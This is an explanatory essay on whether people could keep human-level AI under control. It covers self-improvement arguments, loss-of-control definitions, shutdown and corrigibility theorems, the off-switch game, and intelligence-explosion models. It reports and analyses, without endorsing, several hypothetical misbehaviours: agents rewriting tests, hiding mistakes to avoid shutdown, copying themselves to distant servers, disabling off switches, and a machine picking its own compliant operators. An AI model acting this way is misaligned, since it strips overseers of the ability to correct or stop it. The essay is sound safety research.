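# Could human-level AI be kept under control? The argument from runaway self-improvement and the reply that people keep a role

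## The question, its terms and the two arguments

Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches a skilled person at nearly all mental work. A central dispute in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI, is whether people could keep such a system under control. One camp expects people to lose control because the system would be easy to build and copy, would improve itself faster than its overseers could adapt, and would compete with people for resources. The other camp expects people to stay in charge because they will keep a role, as workers, supervisors or owners, that machines cannot or will not fill.

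For decades this was a matter of theory. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer describes start-ups devoted to AI that improves itself and large AI companies that are beginning to pursue it. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which starting such a process would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing weak cybersecurity to ensuring that the resulting AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed so widely because they had different scenarios in mind. They soon found that they had to define self-improvement.

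### What the terms mean

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work a skilled person can do, at similar quality. A firm could give it a tax accountant's work one month and a structural engineer's the next, and clients would notice little difference. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it can do nothing else. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) finds the phrase "human-level" vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which skills, and AI already exceeds people at some skills. He prefers to ask how far a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, because that combination would let it replace a person outright. The vagueness is a problem here too, because the work excluded by "nearly all" may be exactly where people keep a role.

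Superintelligence is AI far above human level. Aguirre pictures systems that run hundreds of times faster than people, handle far more information at once, and replace companies or nations, where a human-level system would replace individuals. The ordinary means of restraining a clever person, such as locks, audits and rivals of equal ability, might work on a human-level system but are much less likely to work on a superintelligent one.

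An agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked one to train as large a language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) as it could. He didn't tell it how, and the agent carried out every step itself. The model was poor. When Conitzer asked for a better one, the agent tried and evaluated a range of changes, with some success.

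A system is misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent told to make some software pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. It does not have to be hostile or conscious to do this. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list badly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation among the causes that can make a system dangerous without malice.

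Control is people's ability to direct, correct, limit and stop an AI system, even when the system would otherwise act differently. A bank controls its trading agent if a clerk can stop the agent's orders halfway through, even though the agent planned to finish them. If an agent has always done what its users wanted, nobody knows whether it is under control until its plans conflict with what they want. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists similar powers, describing the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

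Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside anyone's direction and people cannot regain control, or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts almost the same definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. If an AI agent wipes a company's database and staff then switch it off, the company has had an expensive accident. It would be a loss of control if the agent had first copied itself to rented servers in a dozen countries and nobody could find all the copies.

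People can lose control of AI without the AI rebelling. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems bypass or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a swarm of agents might disrupt payment networks so badly that no government could steer the economy, even though no agent would be steering it either. Loss of control is also not the same as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the death of all humans, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over how society runs, possibly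 while living in comfort. An argument that people will lose control does not by itself show that any of these three outcomes would follow.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. For example, an agent finds a cheaper way to train language models, its developers use the method to train a stronger agent, and that agent finds an even cheaper way. An intelligence explosion, or runaway improvement, is the very rapid rise in ability that such a loop might produce. Whether the loop produces one or dies away depends on how much improvement each round of research yields.

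Early on, Conitzer's group ran into the question of whether the self-improvement loop counts if people still do some of the steps. Conitzer thinks that if it does, the loop is already running. In a stricter version, AI does everything except obtain more hardware and approve its own proposals, which people still do. Conitzer worries that people would then stop understanding the proposals but keep approving them because the AI argues that they are safe.

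The second camp's argument depends on the idea of a niche, a role in which people remain better, cheaper, preferred or legally required, so that machines do not displace them. For example, a law that lets only a human judge sentence defendants creates a niche, no matter how well a machine could do it.

### Turing, Good and the 2008 debate

The fear of losing control to machines is older than the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the blogger lukeprog (2012) starts a timeline of early ideas with the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and called for the destruction of every machine. The mathematician Alan Turing applied the idea to computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 essay published after his death. Once machines could think, he reasoned, they would soon outstrip people, and at some stage "we should have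 to expect the machines to take control". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing imagines people keeping the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought that even then the species would feel greatly humbled.

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop of self-improvement in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the cost, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance explosively at that point, which he guessed would come in 1978. He accepted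 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", but he bet against it.

Three years later, Good started the loop with a more capable machine. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes this argument, including the condition.

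If it takes an ultraintelligent machine to set off the explosion, people may first have time to live with human-level AI and learn to manage it. That period may be very short if an educated Newton is enough.

The 1962 essay also includes an early niche reply. In a note at the end, the editor, who had psychical research in mind, suggests that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they can draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language.

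The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the fullest early debate over Good's idea on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI system's sudden growth through its own efforts. They agreed on much, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would have almost no precedent. They disagreed about whether one system could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

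Yudkowsky argued that past improvements had come from processes that hardly changed themselves. Natural selection produced ever better animals while working in much the same way throughout, and people then produced ever better science with brains they could not redesign. An AI system that understood its own code could improve its own ability to make improvements, so each gain would help produce the next. He pictured a small team taking some new insights into a basement and building a program clever enough to reprogram itself. He thought the argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two years.

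Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart saw before almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do this. The team gave a famous demonstration in 1968, lost most of its funding a few years later, and dispersed without displacing much of anything. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need not just a few brilliant insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. He also pointed out that only three events, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, had sharply and lastingly raised the growth rate of human capacities, and that each had spread its gains more evenly than the one before. Against the two-year version, he argued that if a system became visible after one year, the world would have another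 year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that a project could keep its security for that long.

According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. They disagreed about whether power would gather in one place. Even if Hanson was right, people would not be guaranteed a role, because many AI systems, none of them dominant, could still leave people with very little.

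### The argument that people would lose control

In its full form the first argument has five premises.

1. People can build human-level AI.
2. Once one such system exists, it is easy to build others and to copy it.
3. The system improves itself, or its successors, faster than its overseers adapt.
4. It competes with people for resources such as money, electricity and computing power.
5. Safeguards fail when the gap in ability is wide, or when any one builder leaves them out.

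So people lose control.

The third premise compares how fast two quantities grow. Sienicki and Sienicki write the difference between them as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the consequential ability of AI systems at time t and C_control(t) is the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither quantity has an agreed unit, that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous. The third premise therefore has to be combined with the fifth, which links the size of the gap to the failure of safeguards.

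The fourth premise usually rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. An agent whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make money by trading would both benefit from more computers, and neither can succeed if somebody switches it off.

The fifth has two independent halves. One concerns the wide gap, for which lukeprog quotes a 1993 thought experiment by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In it, you are locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The other half doesn't depend on such a gap, because one laboratory without good safeguards is a danger even if a hundred others have them.

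### The argument that people would stay in charge

The niche argument is shorter.

1. Some tasks stay with people, because machines cannot do them or because customers, voters or the law want a person to do them.
2. Those tasks include specifying what AI systems should do, supervising them and owning them.
3. The machines depend on people for those tasks.
4. Whoever the machines need keeps leverage over them.

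So people stay in charge.

The first premise has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, there is some mental work that no machine will do well, as the editor of 1962 supposed. In the weak form, machines could do all mental work, but people reserve some of it for themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, rely mostly on the second premise. The fourth premise is familiar from labour disputes, where the only engineers who can keep a power station running have strong bargaining power, whoever owns the station.

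Supporters of the niche argument can also point to how slowly the world outside the laboratory changes. In an essay on self-improving AI that Conitzer quotes, the AI company Anthropic points out that more intelligence does not make it possible to learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, or to hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates. Anthropic expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people. If it is right, institutions have more time to adapt than the speed of AI research alone suggests. In the same essay, the company encourages work on ways to slow or pause the technology.

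### Which premises carry the weight

The first argument looks like a chain that breaks at its weakest link. It is really at least two arguments with a common conclusion.

If one laboratory's system improves itself beyond anyone's reach, it no longer matters whether a second laboratory could have built it, so the argument doesn't need the second premise. It depends mostly on the third, and needs only the first half of the fifth, the wide gap. Yudkowsky's basement is an example of this case. If instead no system ever rises much above a skilled person, but anyone with enough hardware can run a million copies, the argument doesn't need the third premise. The danger then comes from easy copying, competition for resources and a builder who leaves out the safeguards. In a 1988 passage that lukeprog quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have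 enormous advantages in competitive situations. Evidence that self-improvement fizzles out would therefore rebut Yudkowsky's argument but not Moravec's, and evidence that human-level AI stays expensive and in few hands would do the opposite.

Passive loss of control does not require the fourth premise either. People could lose control without any contest over resources, by handing over one decision after another because the machines decide well. Writers on the subject call the slow version gradual disempowerment.

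The first premise of the niche argument, that some tasks will stay with people, is the easiest to accept. People may go on paying to watch human chess players indefinitely, but a chess player's job gives nobody control over an AI system. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, that the lasting tasks are the ones that steer AI, and on the fourth, that being needed gives people power. The two arguments conflict here, because a system that can do nearly all mental work can presumably do most of the work of specifying goals and checking results. People would then keep those tasks by law or preference, and their control would depend on how firm that law or preference is when machines could do the work without them.

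The answer depends on how far AI goes beyond human level. Conitzer distinguishes three possible outcomes if self-improvement takes off. In the first, AI resembles today's but is far better at hacking systems and proving theorems, and it stays largely inside computers. In the second, it also acts directly in the physical world, running factories and building new ones, but still reasons in terms that people can follow. In the third, it thinks in concepts that people cannot grasp. He compares consulting people in the third outcome to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether dinner should come before the walk, but not on the move. A human supervisor could do useful work in the first outcome and perhaps in the second. In the third, the job might still exist but be meaningless.

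Even well below that level, people can keep a role without keeping control. Conitzer mentions judges who decide on bail after a program has labelled the defendant a high risk. By law the judge still decides, but may never go against the label. In 1970 Good described a darker case, which lukeprog quotes at length. An ultraintelligent machine trying to stay switched on could recommend who should operate it, recommend that they be well paid, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. For a while those operators would be able to switch the machine off, but it would stay on. Good added that the machine could then replace them with robots, so that nobody could switch it off. People can also have control without a role. A government that is able and willing to cut the power to every data centre controls the machines inside, even if they need no human worker, supervisor or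 owner.

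## What it means to keep an AI system under control

People use the word "control" for the ability to shut an AI system down, to know what it is computing, to keep its results from leaving the data centre, and to influence its goals. A government that can cut the power to a data centre may still be unable to do the other three. Much of the dispute comes from writers who prove a point about one of these abilities and draw a conclusion about another.

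### Four kinds of control

Containment limits what a system can reach. A developer might run the system on a computer with no network connection, or give it no access to money.

Keeping a running AI system under control includes being able to stop or correct it. *Human Control* (2023), a formal treatment of the subject, counts a system as shut down only when any subagents have shut down too. Otherwise, an agent could obey an order to stop while a subagent, such as a copy of itself, kept running.

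People can understand and approve an AI system's actions only if they know what it proposes to do, can foresee the consequences well enough to judge them, and can refuse.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals of its principals, the people it works for. It can do this without having feelings, just as a chess program pursues checkmate. Alignment makes control less necessary, but it is not the same as control, which has to hold even when the system would otherwise act against its principals' wishes.

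Suppose a drug company keeps an AI system in a locked room with no network connection. The system prints recipes for new medicines, and a chemist decides which ones to make. The company has contained the system and can stop it by unplugging it. But if the recipes are too intricate for the chemist to follow, she can't check them, and she would approve a drug that cures the disease but ruins the liver ten years later. The system may well design such a drug if its developers rewarded it for compounds that pass a two-year trial. A perfectly aligned system with an internet connection and no off switch would treat its patients well, but people couldn't stop it if they changed their minds.

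As systems become more capable, stopping them depends increasingly on alignment. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it has no way to prevent them, so its goals don't affect whether it stops. But if an agent understands its situation and can copy itself to another server, whether it stops depends partly on its goals.

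Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Corrigibility* that it is unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its makers but cannot, since a smarter system may find a way they overlooked. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil, which a sensible engineer would not do.

### Why no procedure can vet every program

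Containment would be much easier with a procedure that could check any program before it runs and block exactly the harmful ones. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proved that no such procedure can exist.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

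1. Suppose a procedure always finishes and always tells correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, in isolation, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful part only if T finishes. It therefore harms people exactly when T halts.
4. The procedure would then solve the halting problem for every T, which is impossible. So the procedure cannot exist.

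For example, T could search the even numbers above two and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To judge the new program, the gatekeeper would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs every day without such a guarantee. They extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and would take the state of the world as input.

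The proof applies to a gatekeeper that must judge every program correctly, which by the paper's definition includes letting every harmless program run. It does not apply to a more cautious gatekeeper, which could refuse the Goldbach program because it cannot determine whether the program is harmless. Engineers could also still design a particular system so that it can be checked. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but stress that it concerns an arbitrary AI. They propose building systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the whole system always halts. A second program could then inspect each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless dummy output.

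This approach requires somebody to write a program that recognises unacceptable outputs, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. Testing every input instead is possible in principle but not in practice, because a 300-bit message can take more forms than there are atoms in the observable universe. The guarantee can also fail when developers run a checked model in a loop to make an agent, unless they cap the number of steps.

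Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a checkable system could do what people want from superintelligence. They argue that formal checking works for train scheduling, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs powerful sensors and a very wide range of inputs. If so, developers could still choose to build a safe system under the theorem, but they would have to accept that it is less useful.

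Self-improvement makes it harder to check that an AI system is safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) allows that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, though perhaps only with impractical resources. But it proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. A second AI can't solve the problem by checking the first, because any AI able to do so would need checking too.

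This result too is about arbitrary changes, so developers could check each new version separately, or forbid any change without a proof of safety. Both rules would slow self-improvement, and a developer in a race would be tempted to drop them.

### The case that advanced AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. But he argues that in the worst case, where a superintelligence keeps improving itself, nobody can have complete control of it and complete safety at the same time.

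Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has worked out that exercise would do them good. As the car relies more on its own judgment, it becomes more helpful, but the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

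He uses the order "Disobey!" to argue that even explicit control must fail, since a machine that obeys the order has disobeyed it, and vice versa. This argument is weak because it shows only that some orders make no sense. No soldier could carry out that order either, and armies do not lose control of their soldiers because of it.

His appeal to control theory is more serious. The cyberneticists Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the thing it regulates. People cannot model a superintelligence. But the theorem describes an ideal regulator, and a night watchman can switch off a machine without understanding it, although he may not know when he should.

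Yampolskiy also quotes his opponents at length. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that well-defined technical problems can usually be either solved or proved impossible within ten years, so early failures are poor evidence of impossibility. Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about the outcome, objects that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design of mind, so one counterexample would refute it. The AI researchers Everitt and Hutter note that choosing the machine's goals gives people one key advantage.

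Whether an AI system counts as under control depends heavily on the standard used. Yampolskiy asks for control and safety "with 100% certainty", which no institution achieves with anything. He concedes that people could trade some capability for some control and get a very beneficial system that poses limited risk. He doesn't think that is good enough when human survival is at stake. His view of how much risk to accept is reasonable, but his proofs don't show how large the risk is.

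### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. A corrigible system lets people switch it off or alter it, does not deceive them, tends to repair its safety devices or at least report that they have broken, and makes sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too. To make the difficulty precise, they study one small part of this problem, which is how to design an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise do its job well.

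One obvious design gives the agent its normal reward if nobody presses the button, and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this design fails if the shutdown reward is either too low or too high. Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to lower that chance to 10%, perhaps by hiding its mistakes, or to raise it to 90%, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Its expected rewards are as follows.

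| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by leaving the button alone only in the middle row. Designers would have to keep the two rewards equal in every situation the agent meets. Even then, the agent would be indifferent to the button and have no reason to repair it if it broke. Soares and colleagues left the problem open. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) explores deliberately designing agents to seek their own shutdown, as in the bottom row, and argues that they need not manipulate people to get it.

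Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents. The first shows that, under six conditions, most of which look harmless, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers finding more of them. It might find zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of options consistently, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs, and it prefers one length of life to the other in the remaining 30 or more.

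The third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to accept a loss now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to influence the button later. More patient agents will accept larger losses to do this. Patience also makes an agent useful for long projects.

Thornley hopes to avoid the problem by dropping the condition that the agent can rank every pair of options. The agent would then have preferences among lives of the same length but none between a short life and a long one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid games. Thorstad thinks this behavior has a serious drawback. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins in a game of two steps and can press a button to add three more steps. The trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the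 long one, and would still do so however many coins the long game offered.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems describe the situation people worry about, in which somebody has asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but prefers to drop it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is going wrong, and an agent with some regard for people would take that into account. Thornley shows that it is hard to build an agent that always does what people want, but it doesn't follow that an agent that sometimes disobeys would ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe.

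This reply has some merit, but it assumes that the agent has enough regard for people to heed them, which is a modest form of alignment. The shutdown button therefore provides little protection against a capable system without that regard.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a machine could have its own reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot in the paper is designed to do whatever is good for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

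Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its expected results are:

- Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off gives 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge gives 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.
- Deferring to a judge who errs with probability e gives 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

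Deferring therefore beats acting only if e is below 0.4. Deferring is worth 5 if the judge is wrong one time in ten, but only 1 if she is wrong half the time, in which case the robot does better to disable the switch.

The robot gains by deferring because her decision gives it new information. If it is already certain that the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and deferring gives 10 × (1 − e), which is never more than 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a terrible judge, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

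The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring is better only if the judge's error rate e is less than 1 − p, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. The judge can be wrong almost 40% of the time if the robot is 60% confident, but must be wrong less than 5% of the time if it is 95% confident. The comparison uses the robot's own estimate, so a robot that is confident and mistaken will disable the switch just when people need it.

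Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the person's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person, and combines this kind of uncertainty with gaps in preference like those Thornley proposes.

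Uncertainty also has drawbacks. A robot designed to doubt everything would be of little use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. They also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

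The robot also has to be uncertain about what its goal should be, not just about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues had already imagined a system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

### How the gap in ability changes the answer

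The robot in the game already aims to serve the person, yet it overrides her once it expects to judge better than she does. In this simple version, that point comes when the two are equally reliable, which is roughly what human-level AI would mean. Real people might keep an advantage for longer, because they know things about their own wishes that the system does not. But as the gap in ability grows, the system has better grounds for confidence and people make more mistakes about what it proposes. How far this goes depends on which of Conitzer's three levels AI reaches.

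At the first level, where AI stays largely inside computers, people can still judge its work when checking it is easier than doing it. For example, a simple program can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. Containment is less reliable, because breaking into computers is one of such a system's strongest skills. Conitzer notes that this scenario calls for better cybersecurity, including at the automated laboratories that companies are now building. The computers are in buildings that people can enter, so people can stop the system if they find every copy in time.

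At the second level, where AI runs factories and robots, containment is largely gone. Stopping the system may mean getting past machines that guard its power supply, or giving up the food and medicine that its factories make. People could still understand its plans if somebody explained them. But a committee that needs a month to study a plan for a hundred factories gives poor protection if the AI can build them in a week, and it will make more mistakes if it hurries.

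At the third level, where people cannot follow the AI's reasoning, their verdicts are little better than chance. In the worked example, that makes deferring worth 1 and acting worth 2, so even a system devoted to human welfare would do better to ignore those verdicts. People might still be able to cut the power, but they wouldn't know when to, so they would depend almost entirely on having aligned the system beforehand.

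Nobody knows whether this level is possible. Some people believe that human understanding is universal, meaning that we can grasp anything eventually, even if we are sometimes slow. If they are right, the main problem is speed, and people could stay in charge of a system that would wait for them. Conitzer is not so sure. He imagines aliens with a poor feel for mechanics who can predict the result of every experiment with moving bodies but never think of the wheel.

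One popular proposal is to have AI do alignment research once people can't keep up. Conitzer replies that if people hand over all of this research, their last piece of alignment work will be building the AI that takes it over. He doubts that they can do that well without a better idea of which level they are preparing for.

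## When self-improvement would run away

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because new ideas may get harder to find and better AI systems may still have to wait for data, computers or people. Economists' models of research give a way to compare these forces.

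### The standard model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it can get out of a given amount of compute (computing power). Let dA/dt be the speed at which A rises. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant, and r determines how much faster AI improves as it gets better. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date that A grows without limit as it approaches. The philosopher Toby Ord, who sets out this model in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The equation would stop fitting before that date, but it might fit well over a very large rise in A.

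The value of r comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995.

1. In Jones's theory, technology improves at the rate dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β). L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. λ measures how well parallel effort adds up. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers work only about 1.5 times as fast, since they duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.
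2. If the number of researchers stays fixed, percentage growth slows down as A rises, because the easy ideas have gone.
3. Now suppose that AI does the research. The amount of labour is then compute times efficiency, or L = CA.
4. Putting this into the first equation gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β). If compute stays fixed, this is the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β.

When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides that rate by 2^β. Improvement therefore accelerates if λ exceeds β.

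Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each doubling of A then takes about 93% (2^(−0.1)) as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the first ten take almost four years and improve A a thousandfold. The next ten take half as long, and infinitely many doublings would fit within seven and a half years. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so the first ten take seven years and the next ten take fourteen. As Ord notes, these models are extremely sensitive near the threshold, while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy.

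Some papers define r differently. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, defines it as λ/β. The threshold is still 1, but r in the two examples would be 1.2 and 0.8 instead of Ord's 1.1 and 0.9.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that a similar threshold exists in a model that also includes data, energy and capital. They also show that limits on electricity or computing speed can rule out runaway growth. This result holds within the model, and in practice somebody would still have to enforce the limits.

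### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson's version of r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles, so researchers can try to estimate it from history.

Davidson and Tom Houlden do this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with the research group Epoch AI's figures on image-recognition programs. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training these programs doubled about 1.4 times. They then make five adjustments to apply this result to a world where AI does the research and compute is fixed.

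| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition record | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers can improve a model further after its main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Hardware no longer grows, so there are no fresh easy gains at larger scales | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is only 0.2 above the threshold, and each of the five adjustments is larger than that. Davidson and Houlden admit that several are largely guesswork. They allow for a result anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

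They then simulate an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate a 60% chance that one year would bring more than three years of AI progress at recent rates, and a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten.

Most of the three-year result doesn't depend on runaway growth. In the median case, replacing the researchers makes software improve eight times as fast. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so the speedup alone would produce four years of progress in one, even if r were exactly 1. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings that remain before those limits. An overseer could therefore face several years of progress in one year without an explosion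 in the mathematical sense.

Cunningham and colleagues made a newer estimate in September 2026, putting the returns to research at about 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources companies put into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. From past data on how the index rises with compute, they calculate that self-improvement would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

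Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Surveyed engineers at the company reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point. The researchers think the engineers overestimated, so the true figure may be lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect of each point is growing, so the current figure may be higher. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

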